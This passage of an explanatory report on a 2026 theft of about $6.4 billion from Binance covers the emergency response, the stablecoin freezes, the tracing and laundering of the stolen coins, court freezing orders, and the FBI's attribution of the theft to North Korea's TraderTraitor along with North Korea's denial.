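Moving the remaining coins is also risky. The destination has to be out of the attackers' reach, so sending coins to another hot wallet that uses the same signing service achieves nothing. Coins sent to a mistyped address are lost for good. A rescue transaction normally waits in a public queue before it enters the ledger, so attackers who hold a delegation can see it and empty the wallet first. Staff can reduce that risk by sending the transaction privately to a company that assembles blocks.

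Staff also have to act before they know what has happened. Stopping the signers is most urgent if someone is misusing the signing service, but it doesn't help if someone has copied the keys, in which case staff have to move the coins. Blockaid's analysis pointed to a leaked key, and a team that relied on it might have left the signers running to move the coins. With a reserve set of shares, staff can stop the normal signers and move the money immediately, then find out which explanation was right.

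The engineer on duty also needs the authority to stop the signers without waking an executive. The theft began at five past midnight in Abu Dhabi, where co-chief executive He Yi led the response overnight, according to Hindustan Times' *As Binance crisis unfolded, 7-month-pregnant co-CEO took 3 am calls* (2026). Her war room grew to about 100 people. A group that size can trace money and telephone other exchanges, but it could hardly have gathered before 20:24.

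An exchange can test these measures by staging an attack on itself. It sets up a wallet holding a few thousand dollars, with the same signing arrangements as its real wallets. Testers then get a delegation signed and start taking the money, at night and without warning the staff on duty. They should record when the first alert appeared, when a person understood it, when the signers stopped and when the revocation reached the blockchain. A team that stops the signers in five minutes but needs an hour to revoke the delegation would have met the first of the 29 October deadlines and missed the second.

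The exercise has to use real signatures. In a tabletop discussion, participants can agree to "revoke the delegation" without checking whether they can do it. The first live attempt would have shown Binance that it had no procedure for doing so. A live drill carries some risk, since a mistake could stop real payments, and testers need temporary permission to do something the signers should otherwise refuse. The exchange should also repeat the drill when a blockchain adds a feature like EIP-7702, because the existing procedure may not cover it.

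### From one laptop to three

Binance suggested in its notice of 30 October that the attackers got in through one engineer's laptop, but its report of 3 November describes three compromised computers. According to Chowdhary, the report also states that the investigation does not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft autonomously.

Much of the explanation Binance issued within hours of the theft still stands, which is a fairly good record for such an early statement. Binance still says that the attackers used a container and that it has found no leaked key, and the laptop mentioned in the notice was probably one of the three. The company had also hedged its wording and promised a fuller account.

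The notice was less helpful about the response, listing the suspension and the revocation of "the affected address authorisation" both as immediate precautions. Binance did not disclose until 3 November that the revocation had come nearly four hours after the attackers' delegation, or that money had kept leaving after the suspension.

An early theory can also mislead the people doing the repairs. If Binance's staff believed on the first night that one laptop was to blame, they may have isolated it and left the other two connected. Binance has since replaced devices and credentials, but it has not said when it disconnected each of the three computers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that the company stressed on 3 November that the attack was neither a single breach nor a simple phishing attempt. That description makes the company's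 defences look better, but it also means that Binance had more than one chance to notice the attackers before any money moved.

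## Freezing and tracing the stolen money

Tether and Circle froze more than $2.3 billion of the stolen money within an hour of the alarm, while coins were still leaving Binance, according to Chowdhary. Nobody could freeze the stolen ether and bitcoin, so investigators have had to follow those coins from address to address.

### Who can freeze what

USDT exists only as entries in smart contracts that Tether controls. On Ethereum, the contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer from them, even one with a valid signature. Circle's contract for USDC works in much the same way. Anyone can check whether an address is blocked, and Onchain Diary found the attackers' main receiving address on the list in Circle's contract.

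Ether and bitcoin move under their networks' basic rules, which contain no such list. Most of the people who run Ethereum would have to install changed software to block a thief's ether. They did something like this once, in July 2016, to recover ether taken from an investment fund called The DAO. Those who objected kept the old rules and still run a separate network, Ethereum Classic.

Several smaller issuers can also block their tokens. The funds stolen from Binance 14 included 62.6 million RLUSD and 27.8 million USD1, both dollar stablecoins, and two gold-backed tokens. Together the four were worth roughly $140 million.

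A thief therefore has good reason to swap stablecoins for ether before the issuers react. The FBI said in its alert blaming North Korea that the hackers were converting the stolen assets mainly into ether, according to The Korea Times.

### The race for the stablecoins

Tether froze the stolen USDT on Ethereum 37 minutes after it arrived, according to Radar Digital. That was at about 21:01, 23 minutes after Taylor Monahan contacted the company. The thieves' address had received 1.615 billion USDT from Binance 14, and Onchain Diary found 1.175 billion still there the next day, so the thieves had moved at least 440 million before the freeze.

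Circle blocked all 823 million of the stolen USDC before the thieves had converted any. They had taken the USDC 17 minutes after the USDT and may still have been swapping the USDT.

The large USDT transfers on all blockchains add up to about 2.49 billion. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, said the company had frozen more than 1.567 billion, or 63%. That leaves about 925 million USDT outside the first freezes, although Tether may have frozen part of it later. USDT and USDC together made up about $3.3 billion, or 52%, of the loss, compared with 40% in early press reports.

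A freeze 23 minutes after a stranger's message is fairly quick, given that an issuer that blocks the wrong address locks up an innocent person's money. An exchange could shorten the wait by agreeing with the issuers in advance on who may request an emergency freeze and how to verify the request.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the frozen money differ mainly in whose freezes they count. Elliptic, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, published one of the later totals. It puts the whole theft at $6.43 billion.

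| Date | Amount frozen | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | $2.3 to $2.4 billion | Press reports and TRM Labs | USDT and USDC |
| 2 November | About $3 billion | Blockchain security experts | All assets, rounded |
| 3 November | $2.85 billion | Binance | All assets frozen or intercepted |
| 5 November | 44% of $6.43 billion, or $2.83 billion | Elliptic | All assets frozen or seized |
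| 12 November | More than $2.7 billion | US Justice Department | Assets frozen by US agencies and private partners |
| 1 December | $2.86 billion | Report on the Abu Dhabi court hearing | All assets recovered or frozen |

Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026) gives both of the 30 October totals, $2.3 billion and $2.4 billion. They probably differ only in how they round Tether's share. Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026) gives that share as more than 1.5 billion USDT, which adds up to about $2.3 billion with Circle's 823 million. Using Ardoino's figure of 1.567 billion for Tether brings the total to $2.39 billion. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs also gave a total of about $2.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

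The $3 billion that Greig reports looks like a generous rounding of the more exact $2.85 billion, which is 45% of Binance's total. At about the same time, Binance was saying that around half of the assets were frozen, according to *FBI links $6.43 billion Binance crypto theft to North Korea-linked hacking group* (Sunil, 2026).

The figure of 3 November is about $460 million higher than the total of the first freezes. Smaller issuers can account for only part of the difference, so Tether probably froze more USDT in the following days, and exchanges may have stopped some deposits. Elliptic's percentage, reported in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), also includes coins that the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, took back from the thieves. The total has hardly changed since 3 November because most of the frozen assets are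 dollar tokens, which kept their value when the rest of the market fell that month.

These figures cover money that was frozen or intercepted, none of which Binance has back. A frozen token is still at the thief's address, but nobody can spend it. An intercepted coin was stopped in transit or moved out of the thief's reach. A coin is recovered only when Binance can spend it again, which usually requires a further decision by an issuer or a court.

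### Following 195,460 ether

In The Wall Street Journal's *The U.S. Cracked a 3.4 Billion Crypto Heist* (2024), Matthew Price, a former US tax investigator who ran investigations at Binance, compared a bitcoin thief to "a guy that robbed a bank in the snow". The ledger keeps a record of every transaction, but tracers still have to work out which addresses belong to the same people.

On Bitcoin, investigators look for payments that combine coins from several addresses. Each address needs its own signature, so one person probably controls them all. On Ethereum, they look at who sent a new address the money for its fees and which addresses send their coins to the same place.

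The public ledger records the first two steps of the following path. The other three are invented, based on what the thieves did with other coins in November.

1. Binance 14 sends 167,464.25 ETH to a new address, and 24 seconds later Binance 16 sends it another 28,005.6 ETH. Binance has confirmed the theft, so the address must belong to the attackers.
2. That address sends 195,460 ETH, all but about 10 of its ether, to a second new address. The ledger shows no payment in return, so a tracer assumes that the owner is the same.
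3. The second address splits its ether into 16 batches of 12,000 ETH, with 3,460 ETH left over. The tracer now has 17 holdings to watch but is no less certain about any of them.
4. One batch goes to THORChain, a service that swaps coins on one blockchain for coins on another without checking anyone's identity. At the prices of 20 November it pays out about 330 BTC. The sender has to state which Bitcoin address should receive the money. That instruction is public, so the tracer can continue on the Bitcoin ledger.
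5. The 330 BTC enter a coinjoin, a joint transaction in which many people pay in bitcoin and receive the same amount at new addresses. Suppose it pays out 990 BTC in equal pieces of 1 BTC. Each piece then has a one in three chance of being the thieves', and the ledger alone doesn't show which ones are.

A coinjoin does not hide a large sum well. If the thieves had supplied 900 of the 990 BTC, a tracer could treat every piece as stolen and be right 91% of the time. Similarly, the thief who stole from FTX, an exchange that collapsed in 2022, put so much bitcoin into a mixing service called Sinbad that a tracing firm believed it had followed the coins out again, according to Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer*.

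Tracers also lose the trail at an ordinary exchange, where a deposit joins other customers' coins and only the company knows whose account it credited. But the police can often get a name from the company. Redbord said further recovery depends on finding funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, examined crypto laundering and found that services that swap coins without identity checks make this harder.

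The ledger also doesn't show when someone passes a wallet's key to someone else. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told Greig that the hackers quickly pass stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that people who think they are watching North Korea are by then watching the launderers. If so, step 2 could have been a sale, in which case the tracer would still know where the ether was but would be wrong about who held it.

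### The laundering in November

By 2 November Elliptic had linked about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains to the theft, with some 40,000 transactions between them. The launderers had been moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds for roughly 83 hours. By 20 November the count had reached 27,000 wallets, 16 blockchains and 90,000 transactions.

These numbers show how busy the launderers were, but not how much money they had laundered, because creating a wallet is free and a program can create thousands. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, described the process as "on autopilot". He thought people were more likely to be supervising ordinary automation than leaving the decisions to an AI agent. An investigator at Chainalysis told Greig that the next stage started automatically once a wallet received funds.

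On 7 November the stolen bitcoin and the main holdings of ether had not moved, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Most of the unfrozen money was in a few large, publicly visible wallets that nobody could freeze. Former FBI deputy director Cynthia Kaiser was probably too pessimistic about the tracing when she said that about half of the stolen money had moved so many times that recovering more would be incredibly difficult.

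By that date the launderers had turned about $175 million into some 2,300 BTC. They also created six memecoins (joke tokens with no purpose beyond trading) on the NEAR blockchain and moved about $430,000 through markets they had set up for them, according to Whale Alert's *Elliptic says Binance hack launderers used six NEAR memecoins* (2026). In such a scheme, launderers can use one wallet to overpay for a worthless token that they are selling from another, so that the stolen money looks like profit from a lucky trade. The $430,000 was less than 0.01% of the theft, so it may have been a trial.

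The laundering sped up in mid-November. Between the 17th and the 20th, the launderers emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets, which had held about 488,000 ETH, worth $860 million. They moved most of it to new addresses, usually in batches of 12,000 ETH, and swapped only about 39,000 ETH for bitcoin through THORChain. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that at least 2,310 BTC had gone through coinjoins by 20 November, about 90% of it in the preceding four days.

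That figure is easy to confuse with the 2,300 BTC of 7 November. The earlier figure is bitcoin the launderers had bought with other stolen coins, and the later one is bitcoin they had mixed. Neither includes the 18,270 BTC they took directly from Binance, which had still not moved.

### What investigators asked for, and who complied

On 31 October the FBI, the Secret Service and the tax authority's investigators asked the industry to block transactions "with or derived from" the addresses on the FBI's list. According to Radcliffe, the request covered exchanges, decentralised finance services, analytics firms and the operators of the computers that run blockchains.

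Tether and Circle, the companies that froze the most money, blocked their tokens on the night of the theft, before the public request. The Secret Service says it was working with the industry and the Justice Department within minutes of the attack. It is much less clear how many exchanges later complied with the request, because exchanges rarely announce that they have rejected a suspicious deposit and have even less reason to disclose that they accepted one.

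To comply, an exchange also has to do more than copy the FBI's list. With a new wallet appearing every 25 seconds, a list that an exchange updates once a day can miss nearly 3,500 wallets. Elliptic warned that a wallet can pass a check today and receive stolen funds hours later. An exchange therefore has to trace the source of each deposit when it arrives, and check again before allowing a withdrawal.

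Several decentralised services replied that they could not stop anyone from making transactions. Greig links to one such reply from Symbiosis, which swaps coins between blockchains. Reiner (2026) reports in *Binance hack: Kruw coordinator launders stolen funds* that nearly all the coinjoins went through one coordinator, Kruw, which refuses to block the stolen funds.

### Can decentralised services block stolen funds?

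Some services cannot stop thieves from using them. Tornado Cash, which the attackers used before and after the theft, runs on smart contracts whose creators gave up control in 2020. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to sanction those contracts, because nobody owned them. A website that leads to the contracts can turn visitors away, but a user with some technical skill can send commands to the contracts directly.

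The claim is much weaker for Kruw. A coordinator is a server that collects requests from Wasabi Wallet users and combines them into one transaction. Its operator never holds the coins, but can see which ones users want to include and can exclude some. In 2022, the company that then ran Wasabi's main coordinator announced that it would exclude some coins.

No single company can stop a swap on THORChain, but the operators of its computers can vote to halt trading. After the Bybit theft in 2025, some of them voted to stop trading in ether, but others quickly reversed the decision.

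Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency authority to move the thieves' coins to a protected wallet without their key. The council has 12 members and can change the network's software in an emergency if nine of them agree. An independent investigator known as SomaXBT puts the amount moved at about $32 million. All the ether and ARB stolen on Arbitrum was worth about $30 million at the prices of 5 November, so the council seems to have moved nearly everything stolen there.

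It is less clear whether such services *should* block funds. Critics argue that if nine people can take a thief's coins on a network, they can take anyone's. The FBI's list was a request that no court had reviewed when it appeared, and a mistaken entry could lock an innocent person out of their money. Daodu notes that some wallets frozen after the theft did not belong to hackers.

The phrase "derived from" makes this worse. Suppose the thieves swap 1 million USDT in a shared pool that holds 100 million after the swap. One percent of every later withdrawal then derives from the theft. Read literally, the phrase would require services to block thousands of people who had nothing to do with it. A workable rule needs a threshold, and whoever sets it has to choose between letting some stolen money through and blocking some honest users.

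Supporters of blocking point out that a service can earn fees from laundered money while describing itself as mere software. They also have good reason to doubt that thieves would simply go elsewhere, because a coinjoin hides money only among other people's money, so launderers need a coordinator with many users. If Kruw refused them, they would have to use smaller ones, where $149 million would stand out far more. But blocking by only part of the industry may achieve little. After stealing roughly $300 million from Kelp DAO in April, the thieves still moved money through THORChain and two other services while parts of the industry tried to stop them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026).

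The case for blocking is strongest when somebody already controls the service and the address received its coins directly from Binance's wallets, because the evidence is public and the risk of harming a bystander is small. After several swaps and a coinjoin, tracing gives only a probability that the coins were stolen, so a service has much better reason to wait for a court.

### The position in early December

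| Status | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or intercepted | $2.86 billion | 1 December |
| In wallets linked to the theft and not frozen | $2.35 billion | 20 November |
| Mixed through coinjoins | 2,310 BTC, worth $149 million | 20 November |
| Confirmed as returned to Binance | None | 22 November |

The unfrozen holdings were worth $3.24 billion on 2 November, according to Basis Desk's *Elliptic Flags First Bitcoin Mixing from Binance Hack* (2026). By 20 November their value had fallen by $890 million, partly because the price of bitcoin fell about 17% and that of ether about 23%. If the holdings were the 18,270 BTC and the rest ether, falling prices explain about $660 million, or three quarters, of the drop. Elliptic has seen few signs of the thieves turning coins into ordinary money.

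On 18 November the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own legal system, granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that Binance's lawyers at Gibson Dunn call it potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind. The sum is the most the order can cover, and *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (The Rio Times, 2026) rightly stresses that it is not money recovered.

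*Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that the court let Binance serve the order on about 26,000 addresses through the blockchain. For bitcoin, this meant sending transactions that carried notices in English, Korean and Chinese. The targeted wallets held about 21,543 BTC, 85% of it in 19 wallets, according to *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026). That share matches the 18,270 BTC taken on the night of the theft, which Elliptic also found in 19 addresses, so those coins had probably not moved.

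An exchange or trader who accepts the coins after such a notice will find it harder to claim not to have known they were stolen, although a thief in North Korea can ignore the Abu Dhabi court. According to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026), the order also gives companies that hold frozen tokens the legal basis they had asked for to return them. Their caution is reasonable because an issuer that pays the wrong claimant may have to pay again. The court ordered 18 firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, the company behind USD1, to keep the tokens frozen in the meantime.

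Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge approved a six-week deadline for holders of the stolen assets to hand them over, and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore. If the six weeks run from the hearing, they end on 12 January 2027. Binance will not be free to spend recovered assets, which must stay separate while the parties litigate who owns them. Arbitrum's Security Council has also said that only a vote of ArbitrumDAO, the network's governing body, can release the coins from Arbitrum.

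On 12 November the US Justice Department announced court approval to seize or restrain (lock in place) more than $1.2 billion. *Binance Hack Money* (Stone, 2026) explains that this is part of the frozen total. *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the department then asked for permanent forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC, which would make the government its owner. That amount is well above the 823 million USDC that Circle froze on the first night, so either Circle froze more later or the sum includes other tokens.

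Forfeiture can lead to repayment, but slowly. In February 2022, US investigators seized $3.6 billion in bitcoin stolen from Bitfinex, another exchange, in 2016. A judge ordered its return to the company in January 2025. Investigators in that case also had two suspects. By 2 December, no arrests over the Binance theft or new sanctions against those laundering the money had become public.

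## Deciding who was responsible: the FBI's case against North Korea

On Saturday 31 October, two days after the theft, the FBI published a short alert blaming North Korea. The Korea Times quotes the FBI as writing that the country "was responsible for the theft of more than $6 billion in virtual assets" from Binance "on or about October 29, 2026". Radcliffe reports that the FBI called the operation TraderTraitor and invited anyone with information to contact a field office.

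The FBI published more than 600 addresses linked to the thieves but no evidence of North Korean guilt, according to Kommersant's *Трамп оспорил выводы ФБР о причастности КНДР к взлому криптобиржи Binance* (2026). It had blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft in almost the same words in February 2025, five days after that theft, and gave no evidence then either. The FBI issues such alerts mainly to get exchanges to block addresses quickly.

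Greig reports that the Secret Service also blamed TraderTraitor in a message that weekend. The agency had worked on the case with the FBI, so its message adds little independent support.

A few hours after the alert, President Trump told reporters at a Halloween party, "We don't know if it's North Korea," but added that investigators might still find that it was, according to ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026). Trump gave no reason for his doubt and was hoping to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, so the remark is weak evidence against the FBI's finding.

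### The companies that named North Korea first

TRM Labs had blamed TraderTraitor in a post dated 29 October. Even if that date is in California time, the post appeared within 11 hours of the first transfer. "We make this judgment with high confidence," the company wrote, according to the Associated Press. Intelligence agencies use "high confidence" for a judgment that rests on good information but is not necessarily certain.

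TRM compared the theft with those from Bybit and the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO. *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the features TRM cited: small withdrawals from Tornado Cash to fund the attackers' wallet, preparation well before the theft, and signatures the attackers collected in advance and used in one burst.

Chainalysis reached the same conclusion the next morning, based on blockchain activity it saw in the first hours, according to its report *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). The report says the thieves swapped $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether in about 20 minutes, giving up 12% to hold an asset that no issuer could freeze. Thieves who accept that loss have probably planned for a freeze, but any experienced cryptocurrency thief would do so.

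The agreement between these companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all reading the same public ledger and knew who usually commits such thefts. In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, the security researcher samczsun recalls that identifying the Bybit thieves was easy, since only one known group had stolen billions from exchanges. He and his colleagues first assumed that malware on the Bybit signers' computers had interfered with the signing, but the attackers had altered the website of Safe{Wallet}, the wallet software that Bybit used. The FBI later agreed with the researchers about who was responsible.

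In *It's always North Korea*, White (2026) said North Korea was "very likely" responsible before the tracing companies had published anything, reasoning that it is behind almost every crypto theft of this size.

Past thefts are evidence, but they can mislead. Ilya Lichtenstein, who stole about 120,000 bitcoin from Bitfinex in 2016, was living in New York when police arrested him. Most of the record of North Korean thefts also comes from earlier findings by the FBI and the same tracing companies. If they wrongly blamed North Korea for a few thefts, each mistake would make the next one look more plausible.

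### What connects a theft with a culprit

Investigators use several kinds of evidence, and the public has seen only some of them in this case.

| Kind of evidence | What is public about the Binance theft | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations on the blockchain | Tornado Cash funding and small rehearsals | Other thieves can do the same |
| Wallets shared with earlier thefts | A link that the tracing company Elliptic reported to the Bitget theft | Different thieves may use the same launderer |
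| Malware and servers | A general description from Binance | Attackers can imitate another group's code |
| Methods of deception | The fake job interview and the coding test | Several groups use them |
| Secret intelligence | Nothing | Outsiders cannot check it |

White reports that Elliptic connected one of the wallets that received Binance's money to the theft from Bitget earlier in 2026. This link is the most specific of the public clues. Someone trying to frame North Korea could send stolen coins to such a wallet, but would be giving them to whoever controls it. A more realistic alternative is that different thieves used the same launderer. Michael Barnhart of DTEX believes that TraderTraitor hands its coins to Chinese launderers, who may have other customers. The link also points to North Korea only if North Koreans robbed Bitget, as Bitget says they did.

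Malware can be stronger evidence than a money trail, because programmers reuse code and attackers reuse servers. If the malware on Engineer B's computer had contacted a server used in an earlier North Korean attack, that would be strong evidence of North Korean involvement. But Binance is withholding some technical details and says the attackers' software deleted many of its own traces. Attackers can also plant code to mislead investigators. In 2018, Russian military hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware made to resemble North Korean work, and some analysts blamed North Korea at first.

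The fake interview fits a pattern described in the FBI's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024), which said North Koreans were running "highly tailored, difficult-to-detect" campaigns against staff at cryptocurrency businesses. But other criminals can also learn the method from such warnings, and posing as a recruiter takes little equipment.

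The FBI may have much better evidence than any of this. It can demand records from email and hosting companies, and US intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants. TRM also cites information from outside the blockchain. Nobody can judge this material without seeing it, but an earlier case gives some reason to trust the FBI in this one. In December 2014 it blamed North Korea for breaking into Sony Pictures and withheld part of its evidence to protect its sources. Several security experts doubted the finding. Nearly four years later, the Justice Department published a 179-page complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The complaint traced email accounts, servers and pieces of code from one attack to the next.

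### How much the public clues add up to

Weak clues can make a strong case together. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose North Korea commits four out of five thefts this large. The odds that it committed this one are then 4 to 1, before considering any evidence. If Tornado Cash funding appears in 90% of North Korean thefts and 60% of others, finding it multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. If rehearsals and signatures collected in advance appear in 60% of North Korean thefts and 20% of others, finding them multiplies the odds by 3. If a wallet link to an earlier North Korean theft appears in 30% of North Korean thefts and 3% of others, finding one multiplies the odds by 10.

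The odds are 4 × 1.5 × 3 × 10 = 180 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. Without the wallet link, they are 18 to 1, or 95%.

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent. They probably aren't, because a careful thief of any nationality would both hide the source of the funds and rehearse. If launderers serve several groups of thieves, the wallet link might appear in 15% of other thefts instead of 3%. It would then only double the odds, and the result would fall to 36 to 1, or 97%. A skeptic who also distrusts the record of past thefts might start from even odds and end at 9 to 1, or 90%.

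Even under fairly skeptical assumptions, the public evidence makes North Korea the very probable culprit, but it doesn't justify the FBI's unqualified "was responsible". To accept that wording, the public has to assume that the bureau knows more than it has published. The evidence also points to North Korea more clearly than to any particular North Korean group.

### TraderTraitor and the units around it

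TraderTraitor began as a US government label for a pattern of activity, and it doesn't identify a person or an office. The FBI, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA used the name in a joint warning on 18 April 2022, according to *Alert*, which Japan's National Police Agency issued about a later theft. Security companies that track the same activity use other names, including Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor*). When the FBI blames TraderTraitor, it is partly saying that the theft resembles earlier ones it gave that label.

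The press often calls all North Korean hackers the Lazarus Group. Japan's police treat TraderTraitor as part of Lazarus, so the name isn't wrong, but it covers groups with different habits. Muncaster mentions links between TraderTraitor and two others, APT38 and AppleJeus, and a reader could easily take them for one team. samczsun separates them as follows:

- **TraderTraitor** spends a long time deceiving staff at exchanges and other companies with large reserves.
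- **APT38** split off from Lazarus around 2016 to steal from banks, and later turned to cryptocurrency.
- **AppleJeus** spreads malware disguised as genuine software, or hidden in software from a supplier.
- **Dangerous Password** sends simpler phishing messages, often with an attachment or a fake video-call program.
- **Contagious Interview** poses as recruiters and gives developers a repository with a hidden backdoor.
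- **Wagemole** gets its own people hired as remote engineers.

He places TraderTraitor, APT38, AppleJeus and Dangerous Password under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence service. Contagious Interview and Wagemole belong to the Munitions Industry Department, which runs the nuclear missile programme.

The Binance theft resembles the work of more than one of these groups. The September approach, which included a coding test in a repository, almost exactly matches samczsun's description of Contagious Interview. The tampered copy of Homebrew in June looks more like AppleJeus. The choice of target, the months of preparation and the attack on the signing process fit TraderTraitor, which has also used false recruiters. One group could have borrowed another's methods, or one could have got into Binance and passed its access to a more skilled team. The FBI may be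 able to rule out these possibilities, but it has not explained how it settled on TraderTraitor.

According to samczsun, TraderTraitor does not use zero-day flaws. Binance's report called the malware "zero-day", but probably only because it was new to security products.

### DMM Bitcoin and Bybit compared with Binance

Two earlier thefts show more about TraderTraitor's methods than the FBI has disclosed in the Binance case. In May 2024, attackers took 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth about $308 million, from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, which later closed. Investigators in Japan and the United States publicly named a culprit about seven months after the theft and explained the method.

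The attack began in late March 2024, when a fake recruiter on LinkedIn contacted an employee of Ginco, the company that supplied DMM's wallet software. The recruiter sent a link to malicious code presented as a test for job applicants. In mid-May the attackers used stolen login data to pose as the employee on Ginco's internal communications system. At the end of May they probably altered a genuine payment request from someone at DMM to send the bitcoin to themselves.

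At Bybit, the attackers compromised Safe{Wallet} and added code to its website that would act only against Bybit's cold wallet. When Bybit's staff approved a routine transfer, their screens showed the transaction they expected, but the one they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

| | DMM Bitcoin, 2024 | Bybit, 2025 | Binance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the attackers deceived to get in | An employee of a supplier | A supplier's staff | Binance's own engineers |
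| Wallet they emptied | One holding bitcoin | A cold wallet on Ethereum | Hot wallets on about ten blockchains |
| What they got signed | Probably an altered payment request | A handover of the wallet, disguised as a transfer | New payments and fifty delegations |
| Did a person approve a false transaction? | Probably | Yes | Not in Binance's account |

In all three cases the attackers used a legitimate signing process, so they didn't need to steal a key. More unusually, in the Bybit and Binance thefts they obtained a signature that gave their own code control of a wallet, then used that code to empty it. According to samczsun, they did much the same to the Indian exchange WazirX in 2024, after running down its hot wallet so that staff would have to refill it from the cold one.

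This is decent evidence that the same people were responsible, but WazirX, Bybit and their investigators had made the technique public long before October 2026, and anyone planning to rob an exchange would have studied it.

The differences between the Binance theft and the earlier ones are only weak evidence against the FBI's conclusion. At Binance the attackers could send requests to the signing service themselves, so they didn't need a person to approve a false transaction. That gave them more control than the attackers had at DMM or Bybit, and a group that learns from each theft might well aim for it. Neither earlier case involved an internal AI tool, but few companies had such a tool for an attacker to use in 2024.

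### Has anyone else examined the case?

Other governments have sometimes endorsed such findings. According to CISA's *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined the United States in blaming North Korea for WannaCry, malware that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017. Japan's police investigated the DMM theft themselves and signed the finding with the FBI, which makes that attribution stronger than one from a single agency.

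On 2 November, South Korea's foreign ministry spoke of a growing threat from North Korean cyber activity and of working closely with the United States, ABC News reports. The statement supported an ally and was not a separate finding about Binance. Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a trade body for British banks, told Radcliffe on 30 October that she believed North Korea was responsible, but she had not investigated the theft.

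An American court could test some of the evidence. The Justice Department is seeking ownership of more than $1.1 billion in frozen USDC and has to give the court facts to support its claim. But it only needs to show that the tokens came from a crime, so it could win without proving who committed it. Criminal charges against named hackers, like those against Park, would reveal far more of the evidence, even if North Korea never hands the hackers over.

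### North Korea's denial

Kim Yo Jong, the sister of Kim Jong Un and a department director in the ruling party, rejected the accusation in a statement that state media carried on Tuesday 3 November. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) dates the statement to Monday. She called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation". She accused Washington of "blindly linking" her country to cybercrime whenever a large case occurs anywhere, in order to brand it a "cyber criminal state".

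She also hinted at a different culprit. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026), she pointed out that the Trump administration had announced plans to confiscate stolen cryptocurrency for a state reserve. She said that whoever looks at where the recovered money ends up "may get a clue about who is behind the hacking incident".

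The US government could gain from the theft, but that does not show that it staged it, since police also take possession of stolen property they recover. If the Justice Department wins its case over the USDC, the government will own those tokens, at least for a while. In March 2025 Trump ordered the government to keep forfeited bitcoin in a strategic reserve, although the order allows it to return coins to identified victims of crime. A government that had staged the theft to seize the proceeds would have no reason to send coins through mixing services, which make them harder to seize.

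The claim that the FBI automatically blames North Korea is weaker. US prosecutors charged Lichtenstein over the money stolen from Bitfinex, and in 2023 they accused two Russians of the theft that ruined Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange. The timing also doesn't suggest that the FBI was serving the president, because Trump wanted a summit with Kim Jong Un and the finding made one harder to arrange.

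In the passages that news agencies quoted, Kim Yo Jong did not dispute any particular transaction or explain the wallet link another way. She could hardly prove that no North Korean was involved, and the FBI had given her little evidence to answer. Still, her denial is almost no evidence either way, because North Korea would have issued one whether or not it was guilty. That spring, a North Korean spokesperson had dismissed similar accusations as slander and mocked the United States for posing as the "world's greatest victim", according to crypto.news' *North Korea denies TRM Labs data tying it to major crypto hacks* (2026).

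However, it was new for someone of her rank to issue the denial. An official at South Korea's unification ministry told Yonhap, the agency behind The Korea Times' story, that North Korea usually leaves such replies to its foreign ministry and that Kim had never before commented on a hacking accusation. The official thought the country was worried about its image as a "normal state". Kim may also have responded for diplomatic reasons. The next day she issued another statement repeating the denial, complaining about US military drills and saying she saw "no need" for talks with Washington, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea denies Binance accusation, refuses dialogue with Washington* (2026).

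### What the money pays for

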